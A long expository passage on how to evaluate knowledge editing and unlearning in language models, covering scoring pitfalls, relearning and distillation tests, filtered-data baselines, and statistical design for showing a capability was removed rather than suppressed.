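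Testing even a good set of neighbouring facts only shows whether the model's answers changed. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) reports that editing a thousand facts changed how a model weighed a document against its own knowledge on unedited facts. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning stayed the same, but it became much worse at distinguishing documents it should rely on from those it shouldn't.

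### Scoring one token at a time

Many editing papers measure reliability as the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly when it is given the correct earlier tokens. If a model gets each token right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it scores 80% but gets a four-token answer fully right only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The gap is smaller if its errors cluster in the same answers.

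This method inflates the score through partial credit. After a wrong first token, the model still gets credit for later tokens that it might never have produced by itself. An answer with every token right doesn't have this problem, because a model that always picks its most probable token would write the same answer unaided.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits under more realistic conditions in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat to correct its wrong answers to questions, one at a time, then let it answer freely and had another language model judge the answers. Six methods averaged 38.5% accuracy, compared with the roughly 96% typical of earlier evaluations. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, reached 61.1%.

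They also changed the conditions one at a time on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. GRACE and WISE store edits in added modules instead of overwriting existing weights.

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens right, with correct earlier tokens supplied | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
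| Task instructions before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| A language model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0% |

More than half of ROME's fall comes from the last step. In the earlier rows, the answer is cut off at the length of the correct one, which hides anything the model adds. One edited model correctly answered "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Such failures show that the edits taught the new answers less well than earlier papers suggested, but they don't show that the model kept the old answers.

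Results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model in sequence. Success under realistic scoring averaged about 9%, or about 3% without fine-tuning.

### Edits triggered by a name

A language model computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the key at "Darrieux" is therefore the same as it would be without "not". An edit at that token adds the same vector in both cases, and only later computation can take account of the negation. Tests on paraphrases can't reveal this weakness because the new answer is right for all of them, and tests on unrelated prompts can't reveal it because those prompts don't contain the name.

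In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues tested nine methods related to ROME with negated prompts. After MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts in one dataset and to 69.4% of the negated ones, for which that answer was wrong. In another dataset, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%. The Wiki-Counterfact dataset is a clear exception to the paper's claim that every method collapses on every dataset. MEMIT's figures there were 77.5% and 6.2%, and the other methods showed a similar gap.

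The main results also omit the unedited model. If that model tends to complete "is not" with the same answer it gives after "is", some of the failure comes from how it handles negation, not from the edit.

In a second test, the edited model had to judge whether a sentence stating the new fact was true. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B completed 93.4% of one dataset's prompts with the new answer, but judged only 37.3% of the completed sentences true. The model may still rely on the old fact, but a bias towards answering "false" would produce the same result, because "true" is always the right answer in this test. Adding matching sentences that state the old fact would distinguish these explanations.

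Context can also bring back an old answer. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, placed text about the old answer before the prompt. When that text was a Wikipedia summary, a Llama-3 model edited with AlphaEdit gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases, although it had given the new answer every time without the summary. The researchers had selected cases that showed this reversal, so the figure doesn't measure how common it is. The model may also have copied some of the old answers from the added text, which names them. Repeating the test with text about an answer that was never right would show how much of the effect is copying.

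### Consequences of an edited fact

Changing a fact in a model doesn't automatically change the facts that imply it. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B. The edited model scored perfectly on the direct test, but it still placed Harry in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts. Of 100 such chains of questions, 80 still led to the old school.

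Their measure, indirect fact recovery, multiplies the probabilities of the original answers along each chain and divides the product by its value before the edit. It then averages these ratios over chains, giving shorter chains more weight. They report an overall value of 0.78 for Harry Potter, but combining their figures for each chain length gives about 0.63. The same calculation reproduces their overall results on the full benchmark. With either value, the edited model kept much of the probability it had given to the answers that lead to the old fact.

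A low value isn't necessarily better, as the full benchmark shows for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Success on the direct question | Indirect recovery of the old fact | Retention of related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME and PRUNE, another relative of MEMIT, left the old fact harder to reconstruct, but they also damaged related facts the most. Losing any one fact in a chain blocks the deduction, so if an edit erased the link between Gryffindor and its school, the model would get a low recovery score even if the fact about where Harry studied was still intact. To make the old fact impossible to deduce, someone has to change at least one fact in every chain, and they may want to keep all of those facts.

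The chains test each link separately, so they don't show whether the model can combine them. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-step questions. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the model should say that the world's tallest building is in Spain. After ROME edits at layer 5 of GPT-J, the model correctly answered 79.7% of questions about the edited fact and 74.9% about the other fact, but only 3.9% of questions that required both.

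The likely reason is that the two-step question never mentions the Burj Khalifa. The model has to infer the name internally, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layer. Copying the edit into six layers raised two-step accuracy to 39.8%, but the locality score fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the model's text became repetitive.

Unedited models also fail many two-step questions. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found that Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% of them correctly from its own knowledge. After fine-tuning on a new first fact, it answered 30% correctly, although models fine-tuned this way recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts directly. The edit therefore accounts for only 24 points of the 70% failure rate after fine-tuning.

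Shi traced the loss to the point where the model uses the result of the first step. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, and the question asks for the head of state of that person's country. At a layer where the model was still using the country to find the head of state, its activations were closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions. Replacing those activations with the ones produced when the model reads the new country's name roughly doubled accuracy. The model could still do the second step, but the edit had often left it with the wrong country.

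A model can pass some multi-step tests by repeating the word it has just learned. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found 1,852 cases in a standard test set, MQuAKE-CF-3K, where the edited answer is also the final answer. Edits also work in only one direction. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

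### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. They added noise to the subject's name so that the model lost the fact, then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. If editing works best where tracing finds the fact, that would suggest that a successful edit changes the stored fact itself.

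*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the correlation between the two was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing was nearly as uninformative for three other editing methods, and for edits that only lowered the true answer's probability, which is closer to removal.

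Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers supply. If so, tracing can correctly locate the information without showing where an edit will work, and a successful edit may leave the original information intact in a layer it did not change. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where optimised edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model. Changing a model's behaviour by editing a component is therefore little evidence that the component stored the behaviour.

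### Replies from developers of newer methods

Developers have responded mainly with better methods. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name produces the same activations as "Japan". Qwen2.5-7B then answered 71% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 54% for questions that relied on its own facts. So changing weights does not inherently cause the failure. But LEGIBLE also erased some neighbouring facts. The edited Qwen model kept 66% of those it had known before, and an edited Llama-3 model kept 46%. Plain fine-tuning kept fewer in both models.

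Other developers have addressed the collapse under many edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.92 after 7,000 edits to Llama-3, compared with 0.02 for AlphaEdit and 1.00 for GRACE. This comparison probably used more lenient scoring than Yang and colleagues, who found that GRACE answered only 3.6% of questions from the same dataset correctly after a single edit to Llama-3-8b under realistic scoring. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports stable performance over two million edits, but because of the cost, it used a language model as judge on only one dataset and not for the two-million-edit test.

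Some developers have accepted the criticism of the scores. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results both when the model is given the correct earlier tokens and when it generates freely, and finds that testing with the correct tokens supplied tends to overestimate success.

### New answers, refusals and nonsense

Better scores of this kind show that a model has learned a new answer, which is what someone correcting errors wants, but they are weaker evidence that the old answer is gone. If an edit makes "English" the most probable native language for Danielle Darrieux, "French" may have only dropped to second place. Steering can likewise override a label without changing what the model can distinguish.

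Researchers need a different test to show that the model can't produce the old answer. For example, they could ask whether Darrieux's native language was French, Italian or German, leaving out the new answer. If the model reliably picks French, the edit probably only made the new answer more likely than the old one. But the model could be guessing from the name, which sounds French, so researchers also need to ask about invented people with similar names. The model should favor French no more strongly for Darrieux than for them, in this format and in others, such as true-or-false questions and questions that depend on a chain of related facts. Researchers need a separate test to check whether further training brings the old answer back.

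Free-form answers can also contain both the old fact and the new one. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses a language model to look for replies that assert the new fact, then deny it without reasserting it. A script that only searches for the new answer would count such a reply as a success.

A refusal doesn't show that an edit has replaced or removed the old fact. The model may still hold the old fact, the new one or both, and Proud and Fram's models could pick out true answers to questions they would not answer directly. A ranking score can even count a refusal as a successful edit. If the model gives 99% of its probability to the start of a refusal, 0.02% to the new answer and 0.01% to the old one, the edit counts as successful because the new answer is more probable than the old one.

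Nonsense output is equally uninformative, because a badly damaged model stops giving the old answers along with all its others. After 1,000 sequential MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8b scored zero on both the edited questions and unrelated ones, even when given the correct earlier tokens. It would get a perfect removal score on a test that checked only whether the old answers had disappeared.

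## How can removal be told from suppression?

A model that has only suppressed an ability can give the same answers as one that has lost it. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, built a system in which the unmodified model drafts every reply and a filter rejects drafts that contain the material to be forgotten. On questions about that material, the system scored about the same as a model retrained without it, although nothing had been removed from the model drafting its replies.

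In a recovery test, researchers try to bring the ability back, usually with a little more training. An ability that returns quickly was probably only suppressed, but researchers have to separate what the model recovered from what it learned during the extra training.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) chose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Because the facts were independent, the retraining could not teach the held-out answers, but it could undo a general tendency to withhold them. If the model then recalled held-out facts, those facts must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

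Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949 (it was 1948). Let Y be the right answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would have come out the same, apart from randomness in training. Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger used accuracy on the held-out facts as a substitute. High accuracy shows that the information is still there. Low accuracy shows only that this retraining didn't bring it out.

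They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets tested knowledge the model had learned in pretraining. The first covered the years of twentieth-century events, the second covered academic subjects, and the third was a benchmark on biology, chemistry and computer security from which they had removed overlapping questions. The fourth set covered the birth years of invented people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. For each set, they retrained the model on four groups of 157 questions and tested it on a fifth.

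The study compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely and other text more likely. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's activations on the unwanted text towards a random direction. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. All three lowered accuracy, though the third lowered it least. But after retraining, accuracy on pretrained facts left out of the retraining returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. On the set of years, stronger unlearning with RMU did not prevent this recovery, even when it cut accuracy to 25% on material the model was supposed to keep.

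For the invented birthdays, recovery was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, which makes the change easy to reverse. Many later studies also use invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for facts learned in pretraining.

To check that the test can detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the facts in the first half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test could still miss facts that a method had hidden one by one in different parts of the model, because retraining on some of them would not bring back the others.

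### The model that was never taught

Retraining can raise accuracy on held-out facts even when the model has no stored facts to recover. In a hypothetical example, a researcher applies an unlearning method to a set of facts, retrains the model on some of them and tests it on 157 others with four-option questions. Two comparison models receive the same retraining.

| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
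|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% |
| Edited | 25% | 70% |
| Never taught the facts | 25% | 30% |

The never-taught model gains 5 points, perhaps because it has learned the question format. The edited model gains 45, so about 40 points reflect information the edit did not remove. With 157 questions, this 40-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points.

Some right answers are guesses, so the edited model's 40-point lead over the never-taught model doesn't mean it holds 40% of the facts. If it holds a share k of the facts and guesses the others as well as the never-taught model does, then k + 0.3(1 − k) = 0.7, so k is 57%. The same calculation gives 86% for the original model, so the edited model kept about two-thirds of the original's facts.

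Deeb and Roger's recovery rate divides the edited model's accuracy by the original's without subtracting a baseline. Here it would be 78%, and a model that had never seen the facts would get 33%. The missing baseline affects how to read their birthday results, because a model never taught the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate below 35% is about what a never-taught model would get, so those two results are the study's best evidence of removal.

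The never-taught model gained little in that case, but it can gain much more. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before the questions were written, so it could not have seen them before. Its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors still rose significantly. A researcher who tested only an unlearned model would have mistaken such a rise for recovered knowledge.

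Retraining can also teach a model shortcuts for answering multiple-choice questions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option biology benchmark. A model with better general skills may learn any new subject faster, so the model that was never taught the subject should match the edited one in size and in the rest of its training.

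Prompts can also add information. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt found by automatic search can hold about 1,500 bits, while specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits. Such a prompt could therefore hold the answers, but the calculation doesn't show that it does. If the search used only a handful of the questions, the prompt would be unlikely to contain the answers to the rest.

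### Which retraining text brings facts back

The choice of retraining text can decide whether a recovery test finds anything. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the full names of ten invented authors, then retrained it on one of two sets of questions. The first set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and the second contained requests for different authors' full names, which shared the sentence form of the forgotten questions. The second set restored the forgotten names far more effectively. At one setting, it restored them after only a few updates, while the first set restored nothing.

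An earlier benchmark study concluded that a shared topic matters most for recovery. Yoon and colleagues point out that its training sets differed in size, so a fixed number of passes through the data gave the larger sets more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and took the highest score reached during training, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text produced about as much recovery as text about the books.

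These results support retraining on questions in the same format as the test and comparing models after equal numbers of steps. Retraining on such questions makes the comparison with the never-taught model even more important, because text in the test's format is also the best at teaching that format.

### Testing the tests on known cases

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked several tests on models whose contents were known. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of 108 invented people, then tried to make them forget 48 of those facts. The comparison models included some that never saw the 48 facts and some in which unlearning could change only the upper layers. In the latter, the lower layers produced exactly the same activations as before, so the facts were suppressed but still present.

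The suppressed models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of never-taught models (AUC of 51% to 58%), but linear probes and relearning both separated the two groups. Kaleem measured relearning as Deeb and Roger did, by retraining on half of the forgotten people and testing on the other half. The two tests gave different results for the ordinary unlearning methods, RMU and negative preference optimisation (NPO). NPO is a relative of gradient difference whose updates shrink as the unwanted answer becomes less likely.

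| Compared with a never-taught model | AUC of probes | AUC of relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed models | 81–91% | 65–80% |
| GPT-2 after NPO, two runs | 52–61% | 61% and 69% |
| Qwen3 after NPO, three runs | 54–62% | 58–61% |
| Qwen3 after RMU | 50–54% | 82% |

Kaleem concludes that RMU and NPO both erased the information a linear probe can read but left whatever makes relearning fast. The evidence for RMU is strong. The evidence for NPO on Qwen3 is weaker than the paper suggests, because with 48 people per group, chance alone would often give an AUC between about 38% and 62%. Kaleem also ran the relearning test on only one model that had never been taught the information.

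The relearning measure may also understate what a model kept. Kaleem retrains models on people no model had been taught about, using the same sentence templates, and subtracts the effect. If similar sentences restore forgotten facts, as Yoon and colleagues found, this subtraction removes part of the recovery.

The probability of the right answer distinguished every unlearned model from one that had never been taught the facts. A GPT-2 that had never been taught the birthplaces gave the right city an average log-probability of −9, while the two NPO models gave it −33 and −36. A model that had never learned a person's birthplace would not give the true city such a low probability. About two-thirds of the drop was general damage, since the NPO models also gave much lower probabilities to the cities of people they had never been taught about.

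Kaleem cites Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, as an independent report of the same gap, but the gap they found is in the opposite direction. Their unlearned models' outputs were close to a retrained model's on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings, the loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than for a model that never learned them, so the facts were about 17 times more probable. Together, the two studies show that an answer can be more or less likely after unlearning than it would be in a model that never learned it, so a test should check for both.

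Yang and Yeung also built deliberately suppressed models by subtracting 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every test that didn't involve retraining.

### Skills that cannot be split

The split design needs facts that are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger say it doesn't suit a capability such as coding, because what a model learns from some programming problems helps with the rest. The same is true of theory of mind. Retraining on the story about Noor's oat milk can teach a model that someone who misses a change keeps the old belief, and the model can use that rule to answer questions about food trucks and books. After enough retraining, even a model that never had the ability could do well on new stories.

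The researcher can instead compare how much training each model needs to reach the same score. In an invented example, an edited model returns to 90% after 50 stories and a never-taught model reaches 90% after 5,000. The edited model needs 1% as much training, so it must have kept most of what the ability requires. The retraining should include equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief stories, and the score should be d′ or AUC. Otherwise a few examples could just teach the model to name the earlier state.

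Lee, Foote and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two skills in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). For Korean, they trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both English and Korean text until the probabilities nearly matched. When they trained both models on Korean afterwards, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster, so matching the outputs of a model that had never been taught Korean had not removed the skill.

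The English-only model had seen half as much text in total, so it might have been slower to learn any language. A second experiment makes this explanation less likely. One model learned all four arithmetic operations, and the other learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the missing problems. The result for multiplication and division was the same as in the first experiment.

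### Models trained on filtered data

O'Brien and colleagues built never-taught models at a larger scale, training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after filtering out documents on biology topics with potential for misuse. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents without visible loss of other abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as models that relied on suppression.

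They also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. Suppression quickly wore off, while the filtered models' scores on the missing topics didn't change. This comparison is especially useful for skills, because text that has little to do with a skill can hardly teach it. If the skill comes back anyway, the model must have kept most of it.

Filtering removed the facts but not the ability to use them. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well.

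A filtered model is an imperfect standard. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the remaining data may contain related information and that the result depends on one way of training. Results also vary by chance. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, the results for one fact in ten shifted by 0.93 nats or more, a factor of at least 2.5 in probability. If an edited model differs from a single retrained model by less than that, the difference is weak evidence that the edit failed.

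### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues first suppressed a skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the suppressed model into a new network with random weights. The student relearned the skill much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on data filtered to exclude the skill. This is because the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, where the suppressed skill hardly appears.

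The student also learns whatever capability the teacher still shows. A teacher treated with RMU still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for a teacher treated with another method, and it had lost more of its ability to add and subtract. Its student relearned multiplication and division more easily.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

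θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the original to discard. With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts from random weights. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method matched filtering for 60% to 80% of the computing cost, and only 0.01% of the training data needed labels. It did less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model, where scores on a general exam fell by about 5% on average. Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

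The original, filtered and distilled models answer different questions in a recovery test.

| Comparison model | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with the same retraining | The most that a recovery could restore | Gives no estimate of new learning |
| A model trained without the data | How much the retraining teaches | Expensive, and requires finding all the relevant data |
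| A student distilled from the edited model | How fast a network relearns with only what the edited model's outputs reveal | Keeps whatever those outputs still show, and may be a weaker model overall |

A filtered model probably can't be built for theory of mind. Stories, news and conversations are full of people's beliefs, and a model trained without those texts would also lack much else. Sahin and colleagues' results suggest that it might even learn part of the mechanism from computer code.

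A more practical comparison is with a distilled student, a model trained to imitate the edited model's outputs. If the edited model relearns false-belief stories much faster than the student learns them, its weights probably contain something its outputs don't show. To check that the student isn't just slower at learning in general, the researcher can teach both models an unrelated skill that neither has. If both models learn false-belief stories equally fast, the result is ambiguous, because the student may have picked up the ability from outputs that still reflected it.

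### Three levels of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In behavioural suppression, the model stops giving the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. In representation-level attenuation, its internal traces of the information weaken but don't disappear. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one trained without the data, both in its outputs and internally. None of the methods reviewed in the paper achieved true forgetting.

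Some methods designed for removal seem to work by recognising the forgotten material. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on invented authors. Before unlearning, the model's activations were similar for authors it was meant to forget, authors it was meant to remember and authors it had never seen. After unlearning, the activations for the forgotten authors formed a separate cluster, far from those for the never-seen authors. If the model had truly forgotten them, the two groups should have produced similar activations. The model also got worse at answering an ordinary question when a question about a forgotten author was added to it, as if the author's name had triggered a general suppression of knowledge.

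The levels are useful names for kinds of evidence, but they don't form a reliable scale. In Kaleem's study, linear probes detected less of the targeted knowledge after RMU than after NPO, yet the model relearned the facts more easily after RMU, so weaker traces in the activations don't necessarily make relearning slower. Nonlinear traces can also survive when linear probes fail, so a claim of true forgetting needs a recovery test as well as a probe.

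### When suppression is enough

Suppression is sometimes enough. Shankar and colleagues consider it sufficient for a publisher who wants a model to stop reproducing a novel word for word. Ren and colleagues argue more generally that suppression can be enough in commercial use, provided the model doesn't produce the material under the conditions its developer expects.

The two surveys differ on other purposes. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, but that data-protection law may require removal. Shankar and colleagues require true forgetting for hazardous knowledge but only weakened representations for personal information. Much of the disagreement about hazardous knowledge depends on who can change the model. A company that keeps the weights private can monitor requests and prevent outsiders from retraining the model, but it can do neither once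 it publishes the weights.

Suppression can also fail without an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues' results with encyclopedia text show that harmless training can undo suppression, and customers often fine-tune models on their own documents. A developer who relies on suppression should therefore repeat the tests after the kinds of fine-tuning customers are likely to do.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that an assistant may also keep the same information outside the model's weights, in a search index, a cache or its record of past conversations. Changing the weights does not affect those copies. A filter on the final answer can block them all, but it leaves the information in place.

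Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. They still aim for removal because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how hard suppressed information is to reach. Suppression is easier to defend where a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice, as with a quoted paragraph, than where a single failure would do serious harm.

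## How should a test of capability removal be designed?

A full evaluation combines the controls from earlier sections into one experiment. Suppose a researcher claims that an edit to a model's weights removed belief tracking, the ability to work out what a character believes from what the character saw. The researcher should settle most of the design before seeing any results, because any choice made afterward could be made to favor the edit.

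| Stage | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim and what would refute it | The claim changed to fit the results |
| 2. Choose the layer and strength on separate data | The setting was lucky |
| 3. Fix the comparison edits | Any equally large change would have done the same |
| 4. Run belief, photograph and control stories | Response bias, loss of a wider ability, general damage |
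| 5. Vary the wording and answer format | The edit changed a preference for a letter or word |
| 6. Attempt recovery | The edit only suppressed the ability |
| 7. Decide by the rule written at stage 1 | The researcher counted only the favourable results |

### Stating the claim

Of the two meanings of theory of mind that Hu and colleagues separate, a removal claim should use the one about answers, because a model that tracks beliefs by some unusual method still has the capability. A testable version has three parts:

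- In every listed format, the model's logit margins no longer depend on what the character saw. The AUC must be below 60%, even at the upper end of its confidence interval.
- Accuracy on photograph stories and two other control tasks changes by less than 3 points.
- Relearning the ability takes at least 80% as many stories as teaching it to a student distilled from the edited model.

Failing any part refutes the claim. The numbers are judgement calls, so the researcher has to fix them in advance. An AUC of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, so even a model within this limit could still have a trace of the ability.

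The stories also need checking before the edit. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, require stories that can't be solved by simple association or by noticing whatever stands out, and recommend varying the order of tasks and the phrasing of questions. Newly written stories are safer than published ones, which the model may have memorised.

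### Choosing the layer and strength

A search over 32 layers and nine strengths covers 288 settings. If none had any real effect, about 14 would appear significant at the 5% level. Picking the best setting also exaggerates its effect. If all 288 were equally good and their errors independent, the best-scoring setting would look about 2.9 standard errors better than it is, or nearly six points if the standard error is two points. Errors are similar at neighbouring layers, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but measuring it requires new data.

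Raj used one set of questions to choose the layer and strength for each behaviour, then tested those settings unchanged on new questions. The average effect on behaviour was nearly the same on both sets (12.5 and 12.4 percentage points), but the limits on side effects held less reliably. With a permitted loss of three points, all 55 chosen settings met the limit on the first set, but only 40 both produced the effect and met the limit on the new questions. Researchers testing removal should expect the same problem, because searching for settings that spare the control tasks favours those that scored well on them by chance.

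The search should minimise the AUC on belief stories. If it minimised false-belief accuracy, it would tend to select the setting with the strongest bias toward reality.

*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a useful tie-breaker for strengths that score about equally well, choosing one in a stable region of the curve over an isolated peak. It
 then keeps that strength fixed when the prompts change, which prevents tuning it for each test.

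### Fixing the comparisons

The researcher matches the comparison edits to the chosen edit by their effect on unrelated prompts. The researcher should also decide how many comparisons to run, because the number limits how small the p-value can be. With 20 comparisons, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, or 4.8%, even if the chosen edit has a larger effect than all of them. Reaching 1% takes 99 comparisons. Raj used 20 random directions per control and therefore treated the result as descriptive.

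The researcher should also run the evaluation on models for which the correct result is already known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference, and then tests models trained on data with known shares of harmful advice. For belief tracking, the researcher could test the unedited model and the same model with a constant added to the logit of the real state. In both cases, the evaluation should reject the claim that the capability was removed.

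### How many items the controls need

Showing that a control ability has not changed usually takes more data than showing that belief tracking has. Suppose the model gets 80% of control items right, and the researcher wants to show that the edit changed this by less than Δ = 3 points. Under the procedure in *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests*, with a 5% error rate and a large sample, the observed change D must satisfy

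|D| < Δ − 1.645 × SE

where SE is the standard error of D. If the true change is zero, D falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. For 80% power, then,

Δ − 1.645 × SE = 1.282 × SE

so SE = Δ/2.927, or about 1.02 points. If the two models answer different items, n each, and both have accuracy p, then SE² = 2p(1 − p)/n. Substituting gives

n = 2p(1 − p) × 2.927² / Δ² = 0.32 × 8.56 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,045

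If both models answer the same items, only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the standard error. Let q be the share of such items. When the average change is close to zero, SE² is about q/n, so q replaces 0.32 in the formula.

| Design | Items if the true change is zero | Items if the true loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Different items for each model | 3,045 per model | 4,946 per model |
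| Same items, 10% change between right and wrong | 952 | 1,546 |
| Same items, 5% change between right and wrong | 476 | 773 |

The last column shows how a small real loss increases the number of items needed, because it leaves less room before the limit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar formula for detecting a difference, but using it here would be a mistake because it gives slightly too few items to show equivalence: about 2,790 per model for a 3-point difference in the unpaired case. Miller also notes that scoring the probability of the right answer, instead of one sampled answer, reduces the error further.

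The limit should be set in percentage points rather than as a ratio. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* accepts ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 when comparing how medical models treat different groups. On a task with 80% accuracy, a ratio of 0.80 would allow accuracy to fall to 64%.

All these figures assume independent items, and stories generated from one template are not independent. Let m be the number of stories per template and r the correlation between the score changes on two stories from the same template. For templates of equal size, Miller's correction multiplies the variance by

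1 + (m − 1)r

If each template produces 25 stories, as in BigToM, and the correlation r between stories from the same template is 0.2, then 5,000 stories provide about as much information as 860 independent ones. Writing more stories from the same templates could never raise that figure above 1,000, so adding new templates helps much more. In real evaluations, Miller found that accounting for related questions made standard errors up to three times as large. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but treats the question as the unit when calculating errors.

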